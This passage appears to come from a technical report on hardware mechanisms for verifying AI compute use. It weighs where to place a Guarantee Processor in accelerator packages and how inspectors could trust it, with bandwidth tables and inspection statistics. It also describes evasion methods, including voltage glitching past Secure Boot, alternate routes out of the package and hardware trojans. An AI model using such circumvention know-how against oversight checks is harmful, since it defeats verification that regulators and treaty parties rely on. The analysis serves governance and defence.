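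Putting the security logic in the base die avoids both problems. Memory makers have traditionally supplied the base die as part of a standard product, but with HBM4, accelerator companies have begun to commission their own versions. Patel and colleagues name OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD among those with custom HBM plans. Samsung and SK Hynix have also worked on designs that put general computing circuits in or near the memory, according to Petrie and Aarne. A base die with room for such circuits could also fit a Guarantee Processor.

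Nvidia's version is NVHBM, which it offers through NVLink Fusion to companies that design their own accelerators. In standard HBM, the memory controller is on the compute die. It controls when each row of memory is opened and read. In NVHBM, the controller moves into the stack, and a narrower, Nvidia-designed connection links the stack to the compute die. Nvidia says this gives up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4e, uses up to 15% less power, and shrinks the memory interface circuits by up to 67%.

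Moving the controller into the stack would make a security check in the base die more powerful. With a standard controller, data must arrive a fixed number of clock cycles after the read command, so a chiplet under the stack can't hold the data back while it completes a check. It could only interfere by returning errors or the wrong data. A controller inside the stack can queue requests, so security logic beside it could delay or refuse them.

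NVHBM, however, would keep third parties from using this position. Petrie relies on the HBM standard to make one chiplet compatible with accelerators from several companies. A third party can build to that standard, but not to a private connection between Nvidia's base die and a customer's compute die. Nvidia says it designed and validated the base die with the memory makers, and it doesn't mention security functions or space for a customer's own logic. If NVHBM's performance figures hold up in products, accelerator designers will have a strong reason to leave the standard.

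Nvidia could still use this position. If it agreed to add a Guarantee Processor to NVHBM, one design could cover the accelerators of every company that adopted NVHBM. A cloud company that commissions its own base die could add one there to cover its own accelerators. An independent developer probably has the best chance with the memory link in UCIe 4.0 or the arrangement Das Sharma and colleagues proposed, which puts a logic die between the processor and an ordinary HBM stack. Both connect to the compute die through an open standard.

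Even with an open standard, the accelerator's designer would have to test and approve the new part. Nvidia says qualifying memory and integrating it into the package can become a bottleneck for companies with custom accelerators. An agreement that included China would also need Chinese memory makers to cooperate, because some Huawei affiliates produce HBM.

### The chiplet that carries external traffic

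Petrie and Aarne's nearby chiplet would be a separate die. They don't suggest combining it with the chiplet that carries the package's external traffic, such as Nvidia's NVLink bridge, but doing so follows naturally from their design because an interlock has to sit where data enters and leaves.

Suppose an accelerator sends a message through an NVLink bridge that contains an interlock. While the bridge holds the message in a buffer for translation, the interlock reads it, adds to its log, and either lets the message continue or returns a refusal.

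This would solve several of the problems that a device on the cable faces. The interlock could read messages without needing keys, provided the compute die hadn't already encrypted them. It also wouldn't need extra transceivers, which added 300 nanoseconds to each message in the UALink example. The data rate is the same as on the cable, about 1.5 TB/s each way for a Rubin GPU, but the chiplet already has circuits that handle it. Petrie and Aarne's ideal interlock reads a buffer, controls the encryption hardware, and leaves the rest of the data path to the existing design.

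An optical engine is a less convenient place for the interlock. A simple engine converts bits to light without identifying where a message begins, so the interlock would have to decode the protocol first. In a package with eight engines, each would also carry only part of the traffic, so the interlocks would have to combine their records. If a separate chiplet in the package handles the protocol, the interlock would be better placed there.

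An interlock in one chiplet covers only that chiplet's links. An interlock in the NVLink bridge would miss the CPU's instructions unless the CPU connection ran through the same chiplet. The network card's link would also need a check.

AMD's MI300X comes closer to a single checkpoint. Its compute dies sit on top of four input-output dies, which contain the connections to HBM and to other chips. Interlocks in those four dies could in principle monitor both the memory traffic and the external links. AMD would have to design the interlocks, and they would have to handle the memory's full bandwidth.

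Chip makers have commercial reasons to put some security logic in these chiplets. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* describes giving every chiplet, including those for input and output, a small root of trust. This is a protected circuit that stores the chiplet's identity and secret keys, checks its firmware at startup and sets up secure sessions with the other dies. It is meant to stop one compromised chiplet from compromising the whole package. A Guarantee Processor could use the same identities to confirm that it was still connected to the right compute die, but would need its own logic to interpret the traffic.

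Of the three positions that need new silicon, this one is the most open to an independent supplier. An outside supplier of UALink chiplets could include an interlock, whereas the same change to the NVLink bridge would depend on Nvidia. In both cases, the package's designer could defeat the interlock by giving the compute die another connection out of the package.

### A block on the accelerator die

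A circuit on the compute die could reach almost any signal on it. The idea of putting a trusted checkpoint around an untrusted accelerator goes back at least to *Border Control* (Olson, Power and colleagues, 2015). *Border Control* addresses devices whose makers buy an accelerator design from another company and let it share memory with the CPU. A faulty or malicious accelerator in such a device could read passwords or encryption keys from anywhere in memory.

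Border Control puts a check between the accelerator's caches and the memory:

1. When a program starts on the accelerator, the operating system creates a table with two bits for each 4 KB page of memory, one for permission to read and one for permission to write. All the bits start at zero.
2. When the accelerator asks where a page is, trusted hardware looks up the address and sets the page's bits to match the program's permissions.
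3. Every read or write that leaves the accelerator passes the checkpoint, which looks up the page's bits.
4. If the accelerator lacks permission, the checkpoint blocks the request and alerts the operating system, which can stop the program or disable the accelerator.

Most lookups use a small cache of the table, so they don't need an extra memory access. Olson and colleagues simulated two GPUs, a large one with eight compute units and a small one with a single unit, and compared several ways to protect memory. The results table gives the average increase in running time over a GPU with no protection.

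| Method | Large GPU | Small GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware translates every request; the GPU has no caches for memory data | 374% | 85% |
| Trusted hardware contains the GPU's caches | 3.81% | 16.5% |
| Border Control without its cache | 2.04% | 7.26% |
| Border Control with an 8 KB cache | 0.15% | 0.84% |

The result shows that checking every memory request can add almost no overhead, but a modern accelerator makes far more requests than the simulated ones. The simulated memory had a peak bandwidth of 180 GB/s, and Rubin's has more than a hundred times as much. If Rubin moved data in 128-byte blocks at full speed, it would make 150 billion requests a second. At an assumed clock speed of 2 GHz, that is 75 per clock cycle, compared with an average of 0.11 for the large simulated GPU. A designer would need many checkpoints working in parallel, perhaps one for each memory channel. The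 table would stay small, at about 12 MB for a Blackwell GPU with 192 GB of memory.

Border Control also performs a much simpler check than a Guarantee Processor would. It checks whether a program may use a page and treats the accelerator as a black box, so a forbidden training run that used only its own memory would pass every check. To enforce a rule about training, the designer would have to add logic that compared the memory requests with the declared work.

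More recently, *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) put similar checkpoints between the parts of a single chip. It divides the chip into tiles, each holding a processor core, an accelerator or memory. A small gate connects each tile to the chip's network and allows only the traffic its settings permit. Once a protected program has started, a lock stops the operating system from changing those settings. Gates on the memory also reserve some regions for particular tiles. The operating system can still shut the program down and reset its tile, but it can't read the program's data.

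A Guarantee Processor could occupy its own tile. The accelerator's other firmware then could not read the Guarantee Processor's keys or alter its logs, even if an attacker controlled that firmware. The gates on the compute tiles could also report their traffic to the Guarantee Processor, or cut off a tile on its command. Neither use is part of TeeM3, which Asmussen and colleagues designed for machines such as industrial robots, medical devices and cars.

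In an FPGA prototype with the strictest settings, the checks slowed access to external memory by less than 1.5% and access to on-chip memory by up to 20%. On-chip memory slowed more because it normally responds in a single clock cycle, so even a short check adds noticeably to the access time. In three tests with encryption and hashing accelerators, the total overhead was under 5%.

These figures suggest that gates should go between the compute blocks and HBM, where a small delay matters less, and that gates around each block's local memory would be too slow. Petrie and Aarne would ordinarily count an extra cost of 1% to 2% as a significant burden on developers, or 5% where regulation required it. Asmussen and colleagues exclude physical attacks from this protection unless the chip encrypts its memory, so an accelerator whose owner might tamper with it would still need a secure enclosure.

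A Guarantee Processor on the compute die would be very hard to remove or bypass. It would be made with the same masks as the rest of the die, so nobody could divert a batch of accelerators before a factory added the processor. Tampering with signals inside the die would probably take specialised equipment, such as a focused ion beam.

The die could also contain antifuses, tiny connections that stay open until a high voltage permanently closes them. Petrie and Aarne describe an accelerator with thousands or millions of antifuses that works only while they are in the right pattern. If the enclosure detected tampering, it could close enough of them to permanently disable the accelerator. The antifuses have to be part of the original chip design, so nobody could add them to existing accelerators.

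Petrie and colleagues suggest that designers extend an open-source design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Core* (2025) presents Caliptra as a root of trust for data centre chips, including GPUs, and lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as its founding companies. Caliptra checks firmware at startup and provides signed evidence of what a chip has loaded, but it doesn't monitor the chip's workload. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a complete Guarantee Processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years to design.

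The block also needs to keep its records when the power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends memory that only the intended component can read or write. One suggestion is to put ordinary flash memory inside a secure enclosure and filter its power supply, so that an attacker can't cause errors by disturbing the voltage.

The storage the Guarantee Processor needs depends on how detailed its log is. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes 1 KB to describe, so three months of records would take up about 78 GB. But their kernel rate looks too low for text generation. If each token takes 1,000 kernels and the accelerator generates 50 tokens a second, the log grows by 50 MB/s and reaches 78 GB in 26 minutes. At that rate, the Guarantee Processor would have to record a repeated sequence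 of kernels once and count how often it ran.

All of this depends on the accelerator's designer. An outsider can supply the block, but only the designer can connect it to the memory controllers and external links. Each type of accelerator would need its own connections.

### New firmware for existing processors

The processors already on the die could do part of this work without new silicon. One of them, Nvidia's GPU System Processor, handles communication with the driver on the CPU and can reach the rest of the GPU, including the memory controllers.

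New firmware could use that access to read performance counters, record the work that the driver submits and take samples from memory. It could also enforce expiring licences. It couldn't hold back any messages or memory requests, because those travel directly between the compute blocks, the memory and the external links without passing through the System Processor. The System Processor is also much too small to inspect them all.

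Two existing features help keep the firmware in place. Secure Boot blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature from starting. Rollback protection blocks versions numbered below a minimum stored on the chip, so an owner can't reinstall firmware that lacks the checks. Neither feature makes the owner install the new firmware, so inspectors would have to confirm the first installation, for example by obtaining signed evidence of each accelerator's firmware version.

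An attacker with physical access may be able to defeat Secure Boot. The usual method, according to Petrie and Aarne, is to replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. On a chip without suitable protection, the check can wrongly succeed. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check several times.

Nvidia would have to write or at least sign the firmware. If it refused, a project could begin with another component whose firmware comes from a different manufacturer, but would lose the System Processor's access to the die. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update or a retrofit could be ready in two to four years if integration proves simple. Firmware's great advantage over the other three designs is that it could reach accelerators already in data centres.

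### How much traffic a sampling checker handles

Memory carries more data than any other link on the accelerator, but a checker that needs only a sample of that traffic may handle less data than one that reads every external message. In the table below, the H100's external links are NVLink and PCIe. Rubin's are NVLink, the network card, and half of the 1.8 TB/s CPU connection that two GPUs share.

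| Traffic the checker handles | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| All HBM traffic | 3,000 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s |
| 1% of HBM traffic | 30 GB/s | 192 GB/s |
| 0.1% of HBM traffic | 3 GB/s | 19.2 GB/s |
| 0.01% of HBM traffic | 0.3 GB/s | 1.92 GB/s |
| All external links | 1,028 GB/s | 4,350 GB/s |

A 1% sample of Rubin's memory traffic is less than 5% of the traffic on its external links. A 0.1% sample is about a fifth of what Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card can encrypt. Even the smallest sample in the table contains 15 million 128-byte blocks per second, so a checker would soon come across any hidden job that used a noticeable share of the memory bandwidth, though it would be hard to recognise.

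A Guarantee Processor's own computing power also limits how much work it can check. With 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's power, it could recompute at most about 0.5% of that GPU's work. It could not keep up with a 1% sample, but a 0.1% sample would use only about a fifth of its capacity.

The memory traffic needed to recompute results can be much larger than the share of results suggests. In the earlier multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the accelerator has to move at least 403 MB to read both matrices and write the result. Suppose the checker recomputes 0.01% of the entries, which is about 6,700:

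- If it picks single entries at random and fetches a row and a column for each, it reads 220 MB, or 55% of the original traffic.
- If it picks a square block of 82 × 82 entries, it can reuse the same 82 rows and 82 columns. It then reads only 2.7 MB, or 0.7%.

At Rubin's full memory bandwidth, 0.7% is about 130 GB/s, still far below the total bandwidth of the external links. Checking a block is a good test of whether the accelerator did the declared multiplication at all, but a weaker one against an operator who falsified a few scattered entries, because most blocks would not include them.

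Sampling can't replace every check on the external links. The operation-counting scheme still needs the log from every message, and blocking requires a device to examine each message before it leaves. A designer who wants to verify the arithmetic and also limit cluster size might therefore combine a sampling checker at the memory with full interlocks on the external links.

These data rates alone don't require the sampling checker to be inside the package. If Rubin's PCIe link is sixth-generation, an external device could read memory through it at up to 128 GB/s, equivalent to 0.7% of the memory traffic. But the compute die could return false contents, and the device would receive only what was in memory at the time of each request. A chiplet under the HBM would receive the reads and writes themselves.

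## Whether outsiders can trust a processor sealed inside the package

A Guarantee Processor inside the package has access to better evidence than a device on a cable, but it is much harder for an outsider to check. Anyone who relies on its signed reports must trust that its silicon matches the published design and that the accelerator's real traffic reaches it. The accelerator's owner must trust that the processor won't leak secrets and doesn't contain a hidden off switch.

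### What moving inward gains and loses

Signals inside a package are harder to reach than those on a cable, and a processor there is harder to detach. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes this idea furthest by embedding many redundant security blocks in the chip. The blocks check the owner's licence cryptographically and use fresh random numbers so that an old licence can't be reused. Someone who disabled one block would still have to disable all the others.

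Petrie and Aarne point out that security logic spread through an accelerator is hard to audit and hard to transfer to another company's accelerator. They suggest keeping the Guarantee Processor in dedicated blocks with a published design.

Putting the processor on the compute die also stops anyone from diverting accelerators that lack one. If it is on a separate chiplet, someone could divert compute dies before packaging, so inspectors would have to count the dies too.

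The losses are mostly practical:

| | Device outside the package | Processor inside the package |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators already in use | technicians can retrofit it | only new firmware can reach them |
| Who can make it | an independent supplier, if it knows the interface | the accelerator's designer, or a supplier the designer accepts |
| Full inspection | destroys the device | destroys the accelerator |
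| Fixing a hardware flaw | replace the device | replace the accelerator |
| Use with several makers' accelerators | possible where they share an interface | each maker has to integrate it separately |

Firmware updates can fix some flaws in a sealed processor. But the first code a chip runs at startup is often stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, so flaws in that code are permanent. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have found such a flaw in Apple's chips.

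High costs make independent manufacture difficult. The UK Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs about $50–100 million and building a plant to make it costs about $20 billion. An international body could probably afford to design a small security chip and have factories in several countries make it on an older process. It couldn't do the same for an accelerator's compute die, so a Guarantee Processor on that die would have to come from the accelerator maker's own factory.

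### Comparing the silicon with a published design

Publishing the design helps only if auditors can tie it to the chips people use. Baker and colleagues divide the work into stages. Auditors first check that the chip's physical layout matches the one its maker disclosed, then that this layout corresponds to the published circuit. They also have to look for flaws in the circuit itself, which a perfect match would not reveal.

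Some of those flaws could be deliberate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that the US National Security Agency is suspected of having weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the processor together and justify every choice to one another, which would make it harder for a participant to disguise a deliberate weakness as an ordinary engineering decision.

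The published block could also be a decoy that does nothing. Baker and colleagues warn that auditors must confirm it works as part of the chip. To do so, they would need to trace its wires to the memory controllers and external links, so the accelerator's maker would have to disclose at least those parts of its own design.

To see the layout, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the images with the design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of this method on chips from four manufacturing generations. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so a colleague made 40 small changes to the design files. The software found 37 of them, including every change on the 90, 65 and 40 nm chips, but missed three on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 500 false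 alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip's logic.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a better method and missed none of the changes. However, in every generation they found some cells that looked the same in the images but had different functions, more often on the smaller processes. They conclude that the similarity comes mostly from the cells themselves, so sharper images alone may not solve the problem. A designer can avoid those cells with little effect on area or speed, which would be a sensible rule for a Guarantee Processor.

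Leading accelerators use much finer processes than 28 nm. A Guarantee Processor on its own chiplet, made on an older process, would therefore be easier to inspect than a block on the compute die. But the processor is hardest to remove when it is on the compute die, so a designer has to trade ease of inspection against resistance to removal.

Imaging time depends heavily on the level of detail. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from about half a minute to almost 31 days for a chip 1.5 mm square, made on an old 130 nm process. At the slowest rate, one pass over an 800 mm² compute die would take 30 years, while a 1 mm² security block would take two weeks. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that high-quality imaging of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to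 the wiring, costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer.

Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by using many electron beams at once, scanning several chips in parallel, or imaging a different layer on each of several copies of the chip. The last option gives weaker evidence if only some of the chips have been altered, because a change confined to one layer would go unnoticed unless the copy imaged for that layer was altered.

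### How many packages to destroy

Inspectors can destroy only a small sample, so they need to know how much it tells them. The formula for random checks of gateway records also works for packages. If someone has altered 1% of the packages and inspectors examine 300 at random, the probability that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ = 95%

This assumes that an inspection always reveals the alteration. If inspections revealed it 37 times out of 40, as in the Bochum test, the probability would fall only slightly, to 94%. If the alteration were invisible to the microscope, a larger sample would not help.

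| Share of packages altered | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Three hundred packages would cost $12 million at an assumed price of $40,000 per accelerator, before any laboratory work. False alarms would add to the cost. At the Bochum rate, a processor with a million cells would produce about 330 false alarms per scan, or about 100,000 across all 300 packages. Dorschel and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate on three of the four chips.

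Inspectors can sample far fewer chips if every chip has the same alteration. A change to the masks that print a die would affect every die made with them, so a single thorough inspection could find it. Inspectors need larger samples to find alterations that affect only some batches, such as a die swapped during packaging.

Aarne and Petrie propose sampling one finished device in every thousand, which would give a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. They note that someone would have to compromise many devices to hide a large training run, but perhaps only one to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. Random sampling therefore protects reasonably well against hidden training runs but hardly at all against model smuggling.

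### Imaging without destroying the chip

X-rays can image a chip without damaging it, but Dorschel and colleagues report that the method currently has limited resolution unless it uses a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. A lower-resolution image might still show that a package contains an extra die or is missing one.

Inspecting a chip with infrared light is cheaper. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes how a slightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back, because silicon is transparent to some infrared wavelengths. The chip can stay in the finished product. The method is meant to rule out extra circuitry that could make a chip falsely pass its own self-tests.

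Infrared wavelengths are too long to resolve individual transistors made on a modern process. On an accelerator, the inspector would also have to remove the cooling plate and any lid, and the metal in the memory dies would probably hide a processor at the bottom of an HBM stack. Infrared imaging would be more useful for a security chiplet beside the compute die with nothing on top of it. Inspectors could then check thousands of accelerators quickly and send any suspicious ones for destructive inspection.

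### Supervising production

Hidden alterations are a greater risk during design and manufacturing than in later stages, according to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025). Inspectors therefore have good reason to watch the factory as well as the finished chips. Aarne and Petrie describe how an international body could do this:

1. The body locks the manufacturing equipment so that it makes only the approved design. Any other design needs the body's authorisation.
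2. Cameras and staff from each bloc watch the factory continuously.
3. The body sends the finished processors to randomly chosen test sites, where someone other than the manufacturer tests every one.
4. Carriers move the parts between sites in packaging that shows signs of tampering.
5. Laboratories test a random sample more thoroughly, including whether the processors disable themselves when someone tampers with them. They image some of these in detail.
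6. The body assigns finished devices to customers at random, so a customer can't arrange to receive a compromised batch.

An attacker would have to defeat several of these steps at once. Aarne and Petrie expect that even an imperfect version of these steps would make production a less attractive target than the devices themselves.

The procedure suits a factory that makes only Guarantee Processors. If the processor were part of the compute die, the body would have to supervise one of the world's most advanced chip factories, which also makes many other companies' secret designs. The factory's owner and its other customers would probably object. A separate chiplet avoids some of this, but the inspectors would still need to watch the packaging plant that joins the chiplet to the compute die.

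### Authentication between chiplets

If each chiplet has its own root of trust, the dies in a sealed package can confirm that they are connected to the right partners. In outline, this could work as follows:

1. During manufacturing, each die receives or generates a private key that never leaves it. The inspectors record the matching public key.
2. When the accelerator starts, the Guarantee Processor sends the compute die a random number.
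3. The compute die signs the number with its private key and returns it.
4. The Guarantee Processor checks the signature against the recorded public key. The compute die checks the Guarantee Processor in the same way.
5. The two dies agree on a temporary key and use it to authenticate the data they exchange.

The checks take little time because they happen only at startup. Authenticating all the data after startup adds more overhead, especially on the memory link, so a designer might protect only the commands and logs.

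Someone has to make sure the list of public keys isn't falsified. For devices that communicate across a network, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them. The same approach would work for chiplets. Baker and colleagues add that an accelerator's designer normally controls the keys for signing firmware, so a treaty would need a way to cancel keys the designer could misuse.

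Authentication can reveal that someone has replaced a die, but not that a die was faulty or malicious when it received its key. It also can't show that all the accelerator's traffic reaches the Guarantee Processor, because a die with a valid key could still have another route out of the package. Ruling out such a route would require scans of the wiring.

### The Oxford Martin study

The broadest assessment of these methods is *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues survey the ways someone could compromise a chip between design and manufacturing, evaluate the existing countermeasures and conclude that no single technique provides enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues summarise this finding as applying to a highly capable adversary, and note that such alterations could enter through a bought-in design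 block, in the factory or during packaging. An update could not repair them once the chips were in use.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. A Guarantee Processor for an arms-control treaty would presumably need the strictest checks. Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral third-party verifiers and ways for companies to share data without revealing trade secrets.

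Layering the checks helps because they have different weaknesses. A microscope can't distinguish some cells, but supervisors might notice someone changing the design file. A scan can show the inside of a finished package, which supervisors can't see. Layering helps less if one adversary controls several of the checks, as a state might if it owns the factory, employs its staff and chooses the packaging company.

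### Doing without a jointly trusted processor

Cankaya and colleagues respond to the study's conclusion by avoiding jointly trusted processors, as in their Secure Gateway Device. The device's optical splitters let each side check the other's components, but only because the signals travel on fibres that both sides can reach. A sealed package has no place for a splitter that both sides can reach, so the method can't easily be used inside one.

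The drawback is weaker evidence about work inside the data centre. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a wider system that rival states could retrofit. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes, so the approach still needs much more work.

Aarne and Petrie suggest another way to avoid trusting a single processor. Each of two rival blocs would build its own Guarantee Processor to the same specification, and all the data would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A bloc that hid a flaw in its own processor would gain nothing unless the other bloc's processor had the same flaw. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they didn't expect the two to collude.

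Two processors would cost more than one. Aarne and Petrie give the example of overhead rising from 5% to 10%. The part that compares the processors' outputs would also need a secure enclosure that both blocs trust. Either bloc could deliberately cause a mismatch to shut down the other's accelerators. Aarne and Petrie also consider using three processors and accepting the majority's answer, which would stop one faulty processor from blocking the work, but rival blocs would then have to agree on who makes the third.

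Duplicate processors also can't correct false input. If the compute die sent both of them the same false data, their outputs would match.

### Checking the processor against outside evidence

The other reply is to keep the processor in the package but require its reports to agree with measurements from outside. Petrie and Aarne recommend using several independent sources of data, such as memory, network traffic and power consumption, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them.

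Baker and colleagues describe a check of this kind that adds up computing time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators and its power readings suggest that they all ran continuously for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million accelerator-hours. If the Guarantee Processors' signed reports account for only 6.5 million, 700,000 hours are missing, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Inspectors would notice the gap even if someone had altered the processors to leave work out of their reports.

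An altered processor could instead report all the hours but describe the work falsely. Power readings might not reveal this, but a network tap could. For example, it could pick up the large, repeated exchanges of a training run when the processor had reported question-answering.

The benefit of adding external checks depends on how independent they are of the processor. Suppose a violator has a 20% chance of fooling the processor and a 30% chance of fooling the external checks. The chance of fooling both is 6% if the two are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if the same trick works on both. Inspectors should therefore buy their taps and meters from suppliers with no connection to the accelerator's maker.

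A mismatch would show that something was wrong but not what, because a broken meter or a failed accelerator could cause one. Inspectors could still use mismatches to decide which packages to open first, which is more efficient than choosing all of them at random.

### Why a manufacturer might cooperate

An accelerator's maker has several reasons to refuse to add a Guarantee Processor. It takes up design time and silicon, and auditors would want to see parts of the accelerator that the company keeps secret. Customers might avoid a product that a government could switch off. Aarne and Petrie add that chip companies rush to release products before their competitors and often compromise on security testing, partly because buyers can't easily judge how secure a chip is.

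Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to agree. Customers already pay for some of the same features, such as secure startup and confidential computing, because these protect their data and models. Baker and colleagues also point out that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. If a manufacturer could prove how customers used its chips, governments might allow more sales. This incentive works only if governments offer this deal and foreign buyers accept the processor.

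These incentives favour security more than openness. A manufacturer can satisfy its customers with a proprietary security processor, but an auditor from a rival state would have little reason to trust it. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm companies less than they fear, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. A company might still prefer not to disclose the rest to its competitors.

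Public money could pay for an open design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside effort to develop flexHEG would cost $10–100 million. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in flexHEG research grants in 2024, plus an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a broader group of hardware mechanisms. Putting a finished design into an accelerator would still require the manufacturer's help. If the law required every manufacturer to include the design, none would have to fear losing sales to competitors that left it out, at least in the countries that adopted the requirement.

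### Domestic regulation and treaties between rivals

How much checking a sealed processor needs depends on who might be working together to defeat it.

| Setting | Who might cheat | Who relies on the processor | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | the developer | a regulator with power over the manufacturer | signed firmware evidence, company records and audits |
| Export controls | the foreign buyer | the exporting government | the same, with strong protection against tampering |
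| Treaty between rivals | the developer, manufacturer and government together | a rival government | published design, supervised production, random destructive inspection and external checks |

A domestic regulator can question the manufacturer's engineers, demand documents and punish false statements, so it can reasonably treat the manufacturer as a partner in checking the developers. Petrie and Aarne think even software backed by existing security hardware may be enough for such a regulator, because a developer would struggle to hide a major effort to break it.

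Export controls also need little international trust. Aarne and Petrie note that a government can impose them alone. It only has to trust a manufacturer in its own country or an allied one, although foreign buyers would be more willing to accept a processor if they could examine its design.

A government that had signed a treaty could order its chip designers, factories and cloud companies to help deceive the other side's inspectors. Several security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues described this as different from the threats they usually plan for. Nvidia, for example, would be on the American side. Chinese inspectors checking its accelerators in the United States would therefore need much stronger evidence that the sealed processor could be trusted than American inspectors checking the same model in China.

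External devices are easier to check than a processor sealed inside the package. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can buy their own equipment from several suppliers they trust and compare the results. They can't do this with a processor that arrives inside the inspected state's accelerator. That state would still want to examine the inspectors' devices for ways they could leak its secrets, but it could take sample devices apart without destroying any accelerators.

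Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology, then agree on a more trustworthy design later. If the interim standard used sealed processors, accelerators sold under it would keep those processors for their whole service life. A device outside the package could be replaced as soon as the better design was ready.
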